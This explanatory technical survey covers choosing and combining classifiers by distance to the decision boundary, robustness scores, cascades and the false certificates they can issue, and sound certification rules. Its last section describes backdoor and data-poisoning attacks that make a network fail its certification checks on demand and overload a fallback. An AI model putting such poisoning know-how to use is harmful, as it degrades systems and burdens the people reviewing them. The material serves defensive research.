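The raw distances favour classifier 2, although the input is closer than usual to that classifier's boundary and farther than usual from the other's. Typical distances can differ even between equally accurate classifiers, as the digit networks of Le and Cao suggest. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every scan benign has no boundary, so its distance is infinite and it would always be favoured.

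Dividing by the typical distance removes the difference in scale, but even a poor classifier has some inputs that lie farther from its boundary than usual. The last row of the table (with invented percentages) therefore compares how often each classifier is right at the given distance. This comparison is closer to the two probabilities in the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues, and here it reverses the choice again. It requires enough labelled data to estimate accuracy at each distance.

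Even these percentages can mislead, because the choice between classifiers matters only when they disagree. At most one of two disagreeing classifiers is right on each input, so they cannot be right on 78% and 88% of the same inputs. Estimating the percentages only from inputs on which the classifiers disagree would be better, but this leaves less data.

### Selection by a model's robustness

Lassance and De Bock (2026) choose between classifiers by how much each model's probability distribution P could change before its prediction does. This amount resembles a distance, but like the robustness measures of Detavernier and De Bock, it measures change in P rather than in the input.

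To define the size of a change from P to another distribution Q, they compare the odds of any two events A and B:

d(P, Q) = the largest possible value of 1 − [P(A)/P(B)] / [Q(A)/Q(B)]

A value of 0.5 means that no odds more than double. The robustness of a prediction is the largest d within which every distribution Q predicts the same class. Lassance and De Bock prove that it equals

r = (p₁ − p₂) / p₁

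where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes for the input. The reason is that the runner-up can catch up only if its odds against the top class rise by a factor of p₁/p₂, and reweighting just these two classes is enough to achieve this. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the odds have to double, so r is 0.5.

The formula uses only class probabilities, so it works for discriminative classifiers, which estimate the probability of each class given the features but not how common the features are. It also works for any type of feature and takes almost no computation.

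This number can rank predictions differently from both the highest probability and the gap between the top two. For example, one prediction might have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another might have 0.3 for the top class and 0.05 for each of 14 others. The first has the higher top probability and the larger gap (0.3 against 0.25), but the second has the higher r (0.83 against 0.5) because its top class is six times as likely as any other class.

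For a classifier that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function or softmax, p₁/p₂ equals e^margin, so r = 1 − e^(−margin). Within one such classifier, r therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the margin. Rescaling the scores changes r and the probabilities but not the distance to the boundary.

If the true distribution lies within r of the model's, the model predicts the class that is truly most likely. This guarantee is hard to use because nobody knows how far away the true distribution is. The distance measure also covers every pair of events, so one badly misjudged event puts the model far from the true distribution, even if that event is unrelated to the input. Lassance and De Bock warn that r may favour overconfident models and recommend calibrating a classifier first.

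They first ordered test inputs by r and plotted accuracy-rejection curves for four types of classifier built from decision trees. Accuracy rose as they rejected the inputs with low r. On one data set, a random forest was less accurate than two competitors on the full set of inputs, but more accurate than both after about 20% of the inputs were rejected. A classifier with lower overall accuracy can thus be more accurate than its competitors on the inputs where it is robust, and a selection rule relies on such differences.

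Their selection rule works as follows:

1. Call the most accurate classifier on the validation data M₁ and the second most accurate M₂.
2. For a new input, compute the robustness r₁ and r₂ of their predictions.
3. Use M₂ if r₂/r₁ is above a threshold t, and M₁ otherwise.

The paper sets t in two ways. RS-D, the direct strategy, picks the t that gives the combination the highest accuracy on the validation data. RS-I, the indirect strategy, picks the t above which M₂ has the largest lead in accuracy over M₁. Suppose 100 inputs lie above one threshold, and M₂ gets 80 of them right and M₁ 75. Only 10 lie above a higher threshold, and M₂ gets 9 of them right and M₁ 7. RS-D picks the lower threshold, which adds five right answers instead of two. RS-I picks the higher one, where M₂ leads by 20 percentage points instead of 5.

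In terms of the gain condition, RS-D maximises the product of the share of inputs deferred and the fallback's lead, while RS-I maximises only the lead. Both fit the threshold to labelled data, so r₁ and r₂ don't have to be on the same scale.

The experiment used 15 data sets of 569 to 45,312 examples. For each of 15 random splits, Lassance and De Bock trained a random forest and two kinds of gradient-boosted trees on 70% of the data, used 15% for validation and tested on the rest. The baselines were the single classifier with the best validation accuracy and four established methods, including META-DES, that select classifiers by their results on similar validation examples. The researchers repeated the experiment after randomly changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the training and validation labels.

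The table shows the average of each method's published accuracies over the 15 data sets. The brackets show on how many data sets the method beat the single best classifier.

| Labels changed | Single best | META-DES | RS-D | RS-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.57% | 89.36% (10) | 89.55% (10) | 89.60% (11) |
| 5% | 89.12% | 88.91% (6) | 89.22% (9) | 89.16% (12) |
| 10% | 88.62% | 88.35% (6) | 88.73% (10) | 88.64% (12) |
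| 20% | 87.27% | 87.05% (8) | 87.52% (11) | 87.36% (11) |

Both strategies beat the single best classifier on most data sets, but by very little. Without label changes, RS-I never gained more than 0.17 percentage points. RS-D averaged slightly below the single best classifier, mainly because of one data set on spoken vowels. The random forest was far more accurate there than the other classifiers, and switching away from it lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.2%. With 20% wrong labels, RS-D led by a quarter of a point, which gives some support to the idea that robustness helps when the training data are unreliable.

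The comparison with the other selection methods is more favourable, especially when one classifier was clearly the best. Those methods are often meant for large pools of weak classifiers, so they may be at a disadvantage with only three strong ones. The experiment also doesn't include the same rule with ordinary probabilities in place of r₁ and r₂. Lassance and De Bock acknowledge that measures of uncertainty could serve the same purpose, so the gains may come more from the fitted threshold than from robustness.

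### Nearby examples as evidence of competence

Older methods of dynamic selection rely mainly on how well each classifier does on labelled examples near the input. META-DES adds distance to the boundary as one piece of evidence among many. Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *META-DES.Oracle*, describe the method and an extended version:

1. Train a pool of simple classifiers on random parts of the training data. The experiments use 100 linear ones.
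2. On further labelled examples, describe how each classifier behaves and record whether it was right.
3. Train a second-level classifier to predict from this description whether a pool member will be right.
4. For a new input, keep the members with a predicted competence above 0.5 and let them vote, with their competence as weights.

The extended version describes each pair of classifier and input with up to 67 numbers. One is the perpendicular distance from the input to the classifier's boundary, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Others include the classifier's accuracy on the seven nearest validation examples and the gap between its two highest class scores. The second-level classifier learns from labelled data how much the distance matters, so the method doesn't assume that a large distance is good.

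An artificial problem with two classes and two features shows how much selection can achieve. The best of the five linear classifiers in the pool is right only 53.5% of the time, but at least one of the five is right for 99.5% of the test inputs. META-DES reached 94.5% accuracy and the extended version 97%. With two classes, choosing between two classifiers that disagree amounts to choosing the class, so the second-level classifier largely determines the prediction here. The problem also came with 1,000 labelled examples besides the 500 for training the pool, which is a lot for two features.

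On real data, the usefulness of the 67 numbers varied across data sets. The extended version searches for a good subset of them for each data set, but this didn't always help. On a cancer survival data set, the original version was right 76.1% of the time, while the main extended versions were right 72.0% and 73.4% of the time. The reported accuracies are for whole systems, so they don't show how much the distance contributed.

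FIRE-DES uses the boundary in nearly the opposite way from the greatest-distance rule. It removes classifiers whose boundary does *not* pass near the input when the nearby examples belong to different classes. *FIRE* stands for "frienemy indecision region", and frienemies are two neighbours with different labels. Cruz, Oliveira and colleagues (2018), in *FIRE-DES++*, set out the steps:

1. Find the validation examples nearest to the input.
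2. If they all have the same label, keep every classifier.
3. Otherwise, keep only classifiers that correctly classify at least one pair of neighbours with different labels. If no classifier does, keep them all.
4. Pass the remaining classifiers to a selection method such as META-DES.

A classifier that classifies both examples in such a pair correctly must have its boundary between them. *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* (2018) therefore treats FIRE-DES as a way to prune the pool before selection rather than as a selection method.

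Suppose an input has seven neighbours, four blue and three red. One classifier labels all seven blue, so it gets four right. Another also gets four right, two blue and two red. The first classifier's boundary lies outside the neighbourhood, so the greatest-distance rule would tend to favour it. FIRE-DES removes it because it does not tell the classes apart here. A large distance is therefore poor evidence for choosing a classifier where the nearby labels are mixed.

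FIRE-DES has two weaknesses. A single mislabelled neighbour can make an area look mixed, and the method may then remove the good classifiers and keep those that learned the mistake. With few examples, all the neighbours may share a label even though the input lies close to the border between the classes. FIRE-DES++ removes noisy examples from the validation data and then takes the same number of neighbours from each class. In tests on 64 data sets, it improved all eight selection methods and beat the original FIRE-DES with seven of them.

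### Weighting votes by distance

Choosing one classifier discards what the others predict. A weighted vote keeps their predictions:

1. Run all the classifiers and put their distances on a common scale.
2. Turn each distance into a weight.
3. For each class, add the weights of the classifiers that predict it.
4. Return the class with the highest total.

The result depends heavily on step 2. Suppose one classifier predicts class A at a scaled distance of 2.0, and two others predict class B at 0.9 and 0.8. With the distances as weights, A wins by 2.0 to 1.7, but if the engineer caps the weights at 1, B wins by 1.7 to 1.0.

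If two classes are equally common and the classifiers err independently, probability theory gives the best weight for each classifier's vote as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its chance of being right. A classifier with p = 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. Two classifiers with p = 0.8 have odds of 4 to 1 each, or 16 to 1 together, so they outvote it. But if those two make the same errors, as Inoue's networks often did, the second vote adds little, and the ensemble should choose the 0.9 classifier's answer.

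Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, compared five ways of combining networks on three sets of small photographs:

- a plain average of the networks' probabilities
- a simple vote
- an average weighted by each network's confidence
- a vote in which the most confident network gets half as many votes as there are networks
- a "dictator" rule that follows the most confident network

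Weighting networks by the usual confidence measures generally did worse than plain averaging. Weighting them by distance to the decision boundary may do worse too, since averaging their probabilities already gives confident networks more influence.

Mandelbaum and Weinshall found that averaging classifiers' outputs worked better when each was weighted by a "distance score" than when all were weighted equally. The score is high if the training examples nearest to the input, as represented inside the network, have the predicted class. It doesn't measure distance to the decision boundary, so the result doesn't carry over directly to boundary checks. The score worked best after special training. For networks without that training, on photographs in 100 classes, it identified errors less well than a standard measure of uncertainty.

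### Abstaining when no classifier passes

Any of these rules can include an option to withhold the answer:

1. Run every classifier and its boundary check.
2. If the input passes no check, abstain.
3. If all the classifiers whose checks it passes agree, return their class.
4. If they disagree, abstain or use one of the other rules.

This needs only yes/no checks, but it needs one for every classifier. In step 4, at least one prediction is stable and wrong, so distance alone is weak grounds for choosing between them. (A certificate for one member doesn't automatically cover the ensemble's answer.)

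The number of abstentions depends on how often the checks fail on the same inputs. If 80% of inputs pass each of three classifiers' checks, the share that fails all three can be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and is 0.8% if the failures are independent. Adding classifiers can reduce this share but never increase it. However, it also gives an input more chances to pass the check of a classifier that mislabels it. Adding the classifier that labels every scan benign would eliminate abstentions under step 2.

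Abstention has to meet the same condition as a fallback. It is worthwhile only if the person who takes over is more accurate on these inputs than the ensemble, by enough to justify the extra work.

### Choosing the members before deployment

All these rules work better if the classifiers don't make the same errors. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) uses a verification program before deployment to find networks that err together. Its ensembles average the outputs of five networks.

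The method starts from labelled images that every network classifies correctly. Two networks have a mutual error near such an image if both misclassify the same altered version of it within a radius ε. Both networks may fail a boundary check without having a mutual error, for example when a slightly darker image misleads only one of them and a slightly lighter image misleads only the other.

A network's uniqueness score is 1 minus the share of images near which it has a mutual error with another member, averaged over the other members. The procedure replaces a low-scoring member with a spare network that would score higher, and repeats this until no replacement helps or time runs out.

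Amir and colleagues trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, each with an accuracy of about 96.4%. They used 200 images, all of the digit 0, and six radii from 0.01 to 0.06. In one ensemble, two members had uniqueness scores of about 88.5% at a radius of 0.02, while the others scored between 90.6% and 92.1%. Replacing either of the two with a better-scoring network made the ensemble more robust on 200 random test images, which included other digits, and changed its ordinary accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Replacing a high-scoring member of another ensemble with a low-scoring network reduced robustness. Tests on images of clothing gave similar results.

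Examining networks in pairs keeps the computation manageable. A query about a pair of digit-recognition networks typically took a few seconds, and about 1% timed out. Of the queries about a whole ensemble of five, 35% were still unfinished after 24 hours. Attack-style searches also took seconds, but the best of three found 27,703 mutual errors, compared with the verification program's 49,978.

The uniqueness score rewards robustness as well as diversity. A network with no counterexamples near any of the images gets a perfect score, even if it makes errors elsewhere. Some of the improvement may come from adding a more robust network. Selecting members by their individual robustness would be a useful comparison.

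The 200 images are also easy, since all ten networks classify them correctly. A fallback receives the inputs that fail the first classifier's boundary check, and these are probably harder. An engineer choosing a fallback would do better to count shared errors on labelled inputs that fail this check.

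## Does a combined classifier keep the guarantees of its members?

A cascade returns the first answer that passes a boundary check, so it seems natural to pass on that member's certificate too. But the certificate only proves that one member gives the same class throughout the neighbourhood, and a different member may answer for some of the inputs there. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that a cascade can issue false certificates even if every member's check is sound. (The sequence of checkers that Mangal and Păsăreanu run on a single network doesn't have this problem, because the same network always answers.)

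### A false certificate from two sound members

In this example, each input is a single number, and its neighbourhood extends 1 in each direction. Two classifiers, F0 and F1, have exact checks. F0 predicts A for inputs below 2 and B for all others, and F1 always predicts B. The cascade runs F0 first.

| Input | F0 | F1 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, certificate | B, certificate | A, certificate |
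| 1.5 | A, no certificate | B, certificate | B, certificate |
| 3.5 | B, certificate | B, certificate | B, certificate |

At 1.5, F0 fails its check because its boundary is 0.5 away. F1 has no boundary, so it passes, and the cascade certifies B. This certificate implies that every input from 0.5 to 2.5 receives B. But at 0.6, F0's boundary is 1.4 away, so F0 passes its check and the cascade returns A. The cascade's certificate at 1.5 is therefore false, although both members' certificates are true.

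This happens because the choice of classifier changes inside the neighbourhood. F0 passes its check below 1 and from 3 upward, so the cascade predicts A below 1 and B from 1 upward. Its decision boundary is at 1, where neither member has one. The cascade certifies every input, but its certificates from 0 up to (but not including) 2 are all false. The certificate at 0.6 is false even though it comes from F0, the first member. F0 would predict A at 1.2, but it fails its check there, so the cascade uses F1, which predicts B.

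Mangal and colleagues state the result for classifiers that return a class and a yes/no certificate for a fixed radius. A method of combining them preserves soundness if sound members always produce a sound ensemble. They define a cascade as an ensemble that returns the class and certificate of the first member that passes its check, or the last member's class without a certificate if none passes. They prove that cascading does not preserve soundness (Theorem 2.8). Their counterexample, like the one above, has one input where F0 fails its check and F1 certifies a class, and a nearby input where F0 certifies a different class. The theorem doesn't establish how common such pairs are in real cascades.

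### Counterexamples in trained cascades

Mangal and colleagues used an attack-style search to look for counterexamples to the certificates of 15 cascades from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018). Each cascade contains two to seven networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table shows six of the results.

| Images and radius | Best member: correct and certified | Cascade: claimed correct and certified | Share of these claims refuted | Cascade: correct and not refuted |
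|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| Digits, L∞, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
| Digits, L2, 1.58 | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| Photographs, L∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| Photographs, L∞, 8/255 | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
| Photographs, L2, 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |

Adding more networks made the cascade in the first row far less robust than its best member, although it appears slightly better there. The cascade's predictions withstood the search on only 11.17% of the digits, while the best member alone has valid certificates for 95.54%.

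The training probably explains much of this. Wong and colleagues trained each later network only on inputs that the earlier ones couldn't certify, so it may do badly on ordinary digits. A small change to an ordinary digit can make the first network fail its check even though it still predicts the right class, and the combined classifier then uses a worse network's prediction.

The results for photographs are less severe. Seven of the eight digit cascades withstood the attack on fewer images than their best member certifies, but none of the seven photograph cascades did. These published results don't support Mangal and colleagues' statement that this almost always happens. The search can miss counterexamples, so the last column is an upper limit on the cascade's robust accuracy. A slower version of the search lowered the figure for the second row from 7.67% to 4.93%. The photograph cascades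 may be more robust than their best members, but their certificates don't prove that they are.

### The earlier results

Wong and colleagues introduced cascades to reduce the provable robust error, the share of inputs that a classifier either gets wrong or cannot certify. Their abstract reports a reduction from 80% to 36.4% for photographs at a radius of 2/255. The 36.4% figure probably comes from a cascade, since the best single network in the table above has an error of about 47% at that radius. If so, 36.4% is not a valid bound. The certificates for their individual networks are unaffected.

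Mangal and colleagues also acknowledged that cascades make more errors on unaltered inputs. In one cascade for classifying digits, with a radius of 0.3, they measured an accuracy of 65.50%, compared with 88.84% for the best member.

Mangal and colleagues also name a theoretical paper, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*. It asks whether a training method whose classifiers are robust on only a small share of inputs, such as 10%, can produce a system that is robust on most of them. The proposed method works as follows:

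1. Train a classifier and let it answer only where it passes a boundary check.
2. Collect inputs for which every classifier so far can be made to abstain by a small change.
3. Train the next classifier on those inputs.
4. Repeat, then arrange the classifiers in a cascade.

Under the theorem, going from 10% to 90% takes about 30 classifiers, each with an error rate of at most 0.5% on the kind of inputs used to train it. This is hard to achieve because the later training sets contain the inputs that earlier classifiers handled worst.

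This theorem bounds the average error under attack over all inputs, but doesn't provide a certificate for any single input. It avoids the counterexample by assuming that the members are rarely wrong. Suppose an attacker changes an input x into z. A member answers at z only if it gives the same class to every input that could have been changed into z. Those inputs include x, so the member's answer at z is the class it gives x. The cascade can therefore return a wrong class at z only if some member is wrong about x. F0 and F1 disagree on every input below 2, so at least one of them is wrong about each such input, and the assumption fails if these inputs are common. Theorem 2.8 therefore doesn't contradict the average bound of Blum and colleagues, but a member's check can't serve as a certificate for the whole cascade.

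The method also requires each classifier to be robust at twice the radius on its small share of inputs, because a member's check at z covers points up to one radius from z, which can be up to two radii from x. For example, F0's boundary is 1.4 away from 0.6, which is far enough for a radius of 1 but not for 2, so changing the input by less than 1 can make F0 fail its check. Blum and colleagues prove that the larger radius is necessary in general when members are robust on half of the inputs or fewer, and *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates this result.

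Mangal and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023. Neither of the groups whose cascades it discusses seems to have published a reply.

### Certificates based on agreement

A majority vote keeps the guarantee if all its members certify the same class y on the same neighbourhood N(x). Each member then predicts y everywhere in N(x), so all the votes there go to y and the ensemble returns y. If the members certify balls of different radii under the same distance measure, the guarantee holds within the smallest radius.

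This argument works for any ensemble that returns y whenever all its members predict y, including a cascade. A cascade can even manage with fewer certificates. If the neighbourhood is symmetrical, such as a ball, a certificate for the cascade at x is sound under two conditions:

- every member predicts the class y at x
- the last member certifies y at x

To see why, suppose x' is any point in the neighbourhood of x. If a member passes its check at x' and answers, its certificate there also covers x, so it predicts y at x', as it does at x. If no member passes, the last one answers, and its certificate at x guarantees that it predicts y at x'. In the example, this rule withholds certificates below 2, where F0 and F1 disagree, and issues them from 2 upward, where all the certificates are true. However, every member has to run on every input that might get a certificate, so the cascade saves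 much less computation.

Mangal and colleagues prove a more general rule for weighted votes. The ensemble predicts the class with the most votes, whether or not the votes come with certificates. Let W(y) be the total weight of the members that certify class y, and U the total weight of the members without a certificate. The ensemble certifies its predicted class y if

W(y) > U + W(j) for every other class j

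The votes of the members that certify a class can't change inside the neighbourhood. The other votes can, and in the worst case they all switch to the same rival class j. The inequality means that y would still win.

For example, if three of five equally weighted members certify A, one certifies B, and the fifth predicts B without a certificate, the ensemble can certify A because 3 is greater than 1 + 1. If one of the three loses its certificate, the ensemble can no longer certify A because 2 is not greater than 2 + 1. A certified majority for one class is always enough. The same paper describes a cascade that considers its members in every possible order, which is also sound but amounts to a majority vote.

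### What voting costs

Voting can increase the number of valid certificates, depending on how the members' successes overlap. Mangal and colleagues describe three classifiers that each correctly certify 50 of 100 inputs. If two of them cover each of the first 75 inputs, the vote certifies 75. This is the most that three such classifiers can achieve, because they have 150 certificates between them and each input needs two. With no overlap between members, the vote would certify nothing. If their successes are independent, the vote certifies 50%, the same as each member alone. Voting among independent members improves on their individual rates only if these are above one half. At 80% each, the vote certifies about 90%.

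The experiments have not yet shown such a gain. Besides the networks of Wong and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues tested groups of three networks trained on all the training data, with only random differences between members. They also tried learning the weights from data. The table gives the share of images that each system correctly classifies and certifies.

| Training of the members | Images and radius | Best member | Equal votes | Learned weights |
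|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | Digits, L∞, 0.1 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| In sequence | Photographs, L∞, 2/255 | 52.65% | 18.07% | 52.65% |
| Separately | Digits, L∞, 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| Separately | Photographs, L∞, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
| Separately | Photographs, L2, 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

Networks trained in sequence had almost no overlap, so equal votes produced very few certificates. The learned weights usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one network, so the ensemble acted as a single classifier. The separately trained networks instead had too little diversity. With these networks, equal votes lowered the certified share in all eight tests, although they raised ordinary accuracy in six. In the last row, accuracy rose from 54.39% to 57.40% while the certified share fell by 9 points. Learned weights also never raised the certified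 share above that of the best member. Mangal and colleagues suggest training the members to balance diversity and overlap, but leave this to future work.

### Certifying the choice of classifier

Another sound approach is to prove that the choice of classifier stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combine a network that is easy to certify with a more accurate one that isn't. A third component, the selector, decides which of them answers. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, write the design as

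F(x) = S(x) · F_certify(x) + (1 − S(x)) · F_core(x)

where S(x) is 1 if the selector chooses the certified network and 0 if it chooses the accurate one. If the selector's choice is constant within a radius r₁, and the certified network's class is constant within r₂, the combined prediction is constant within the smaller of the two. An answer from the accurate network gets no certificate.

In a cascade, the first member's boundary check acts as the selector. In the example, F1's class never changes, but the selector changes at 1, which is 0.5 away from the input 1.5. The correct certified radius for the cascade is therefore 0.5, which the false certificate missed because it ignored the selector.

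For some checks, the selector's radius requires no further search. Let R₀ be the first member's distance to the boundary, or a certified radius from a Lipschitz constant. A change of size s to the input can change R₀ by at most s. If the first member answers whenever R₀ is at least r, a two-member cascade has these certified radii:

- R₀ − r, if the first member answers
- the smaller of r − R₀ and the second member's certified radius, if the second answers

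With r = 1, the input 0.6 has a certified radius of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, which is its exact distance from the cascade's boundary. This method also reduces coverage. An answer from the first member can be certified to a radius of 0.25 only if R₀ is at least 1.25, and an answer from the second only if R₀ is at most 0.75. Inputs with R₀ between 0.75 and 1.25 get no certificate, even though one of the members may be very stable there. Checks that rely on a solver with a time limit don't have this property, because they may fail unpredictably at a neighbouring input.

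Mueller and colleagues report 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 27.5% certified accuracy at an L∞ radius of 2/255. Horváth and colleagues extend the design to ImageNet by applying randomised smoothing to both the selector and the certified network. Their selector chooses the certified network when that network is confident, meaning that the entropy of its output is below a threshold. If the samples don't establish which network the selector would choose, the system returns a class only if both networks agree on it, and otherwise abstains. To keep the overall chance of a false certificate below a limit α, each of the two statistical tests is allowed an error probability of at most α/2.

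| Entropy threshold | Accuracy | Correct and certified at L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 42.2% |

The combined classifier always uses the accurate network at a threshold of 0 and the certified network at 1.0. A threshold of 0.1 keeps about two thirds of the correct certificates and loses only 3.4 points of accuracy. This is a much better compromise than using the certified network alone, but more than two thirds of the images still lack a correct, certified prediction at that radius.

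An engineer can also treat the whole ensemble as one classifier and certify its combined output. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) applies randomised smoothing to an ensemble this way. The certificate then covers the class the smoothed ensemble returns, so there is no separate choice of member to certify. But every member must process every noisy copy of the input, so five networks and 1,000 copies take 5,000 runs.

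### A fallback that only improves accuracy

Theorem 2.8 doesn't affect a cascade that is only claimed to be more accurate on average. For example, Martins's combination of GRACE and PURSUIT is meant to reduce false alarms without missing more events, which can be tested on labelled patient records. If such a cascade classifies more patients correctly, it is still an improvement even if small changes to a patient's data could change which score is used.

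The theorem matters once the system displays GRACE's check result next to the combined answer. Suppose the patient whose other factors add 118 points has a recorded age of 45. Allowing for an error of four years, the age range is 41 to 49, and the age points are the same throughout. If the other measurements also stay within their bands, GRACE certifies low risk. If the recorded age were 46, the range would reach 50, GRACE would fail its check, and the system would use PURSUIT's answer, which might be high risk. An error of one year could therefore change the system's answer, even though the certificate allowed for four. The label "confident" applies only to GRACE, so an accurate display would need to make that clear or use one of the sound rules above.

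### Forcing a system onto its fallback

An attacker may be able to do harm without a false certificate, by making boundary checks fail. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) show that someone who supplies a trained network, or contributes a small part of its training data, can make it fail these checks on demand. The network behaves normally in tests, but inputs that carry a marker known to the attacker usually fail the check. Manipulating 1% of the training data reduced the share of certified inputs by up to 95 percentage points.

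In one experiment with handwritten digits, the manipulated network certified 95.6% of ordinary images, compared with 95.7% for an untouched network, so a developer who tests only ordinary images would see nothing wrong. With the marker present, the manipulated network certified 10.5%. Those certificates are still valid, but the fallback has to handle most images with the marker.

Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect with two formulas, in which a is the share of inputs that fail the check:

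average performance = (1 − a) × model's performance + a × fallback's performance

average cost = model's cost + a × fallback's cost

If the model is right on 98% of inputs and the fallback on 80%, raising a from 5% to 90% lowers average accuracy from 97.1% to 81.8%. This assumes, for simplicity, that each classifier is equally accurate on all inputs. If the fallback is a doctor who spends five minutes on each scan that fails the check, a clinic with 1,000 scans a day needs about four hours of review at a = 5% and 75 hours at a = 90%. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that checks new software for malware, where a sudden rise in manual reviews could block legitimate updates.

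Someone without access to training can also trigger the fallback by making small changes to the input. An exact check with radius r fails after a change of size s if the input was less than r + s from the boundary and the change moves it straight towards the boundary. In Le and Cao's experiment, raising the radius from 0.006 to 0.008 reduced the average share of certified digits by about 59 percentage points, so a change of 0.002 per pixel might send up to about 59% of the images to the fallback. A developer can estimate this share before deployment by running the check at both radii, but the estimate doesn't cover a planted marker, which may be a much larger change.

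Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing defences against manipulated training, but these had little or no effect. They conclude that these attacks need new, more specific defences. A fallback that could handle every input would keep the system running during an attack. But if the fallback is a group of people, keeping enough of them available removes much of the reason for automating the task.
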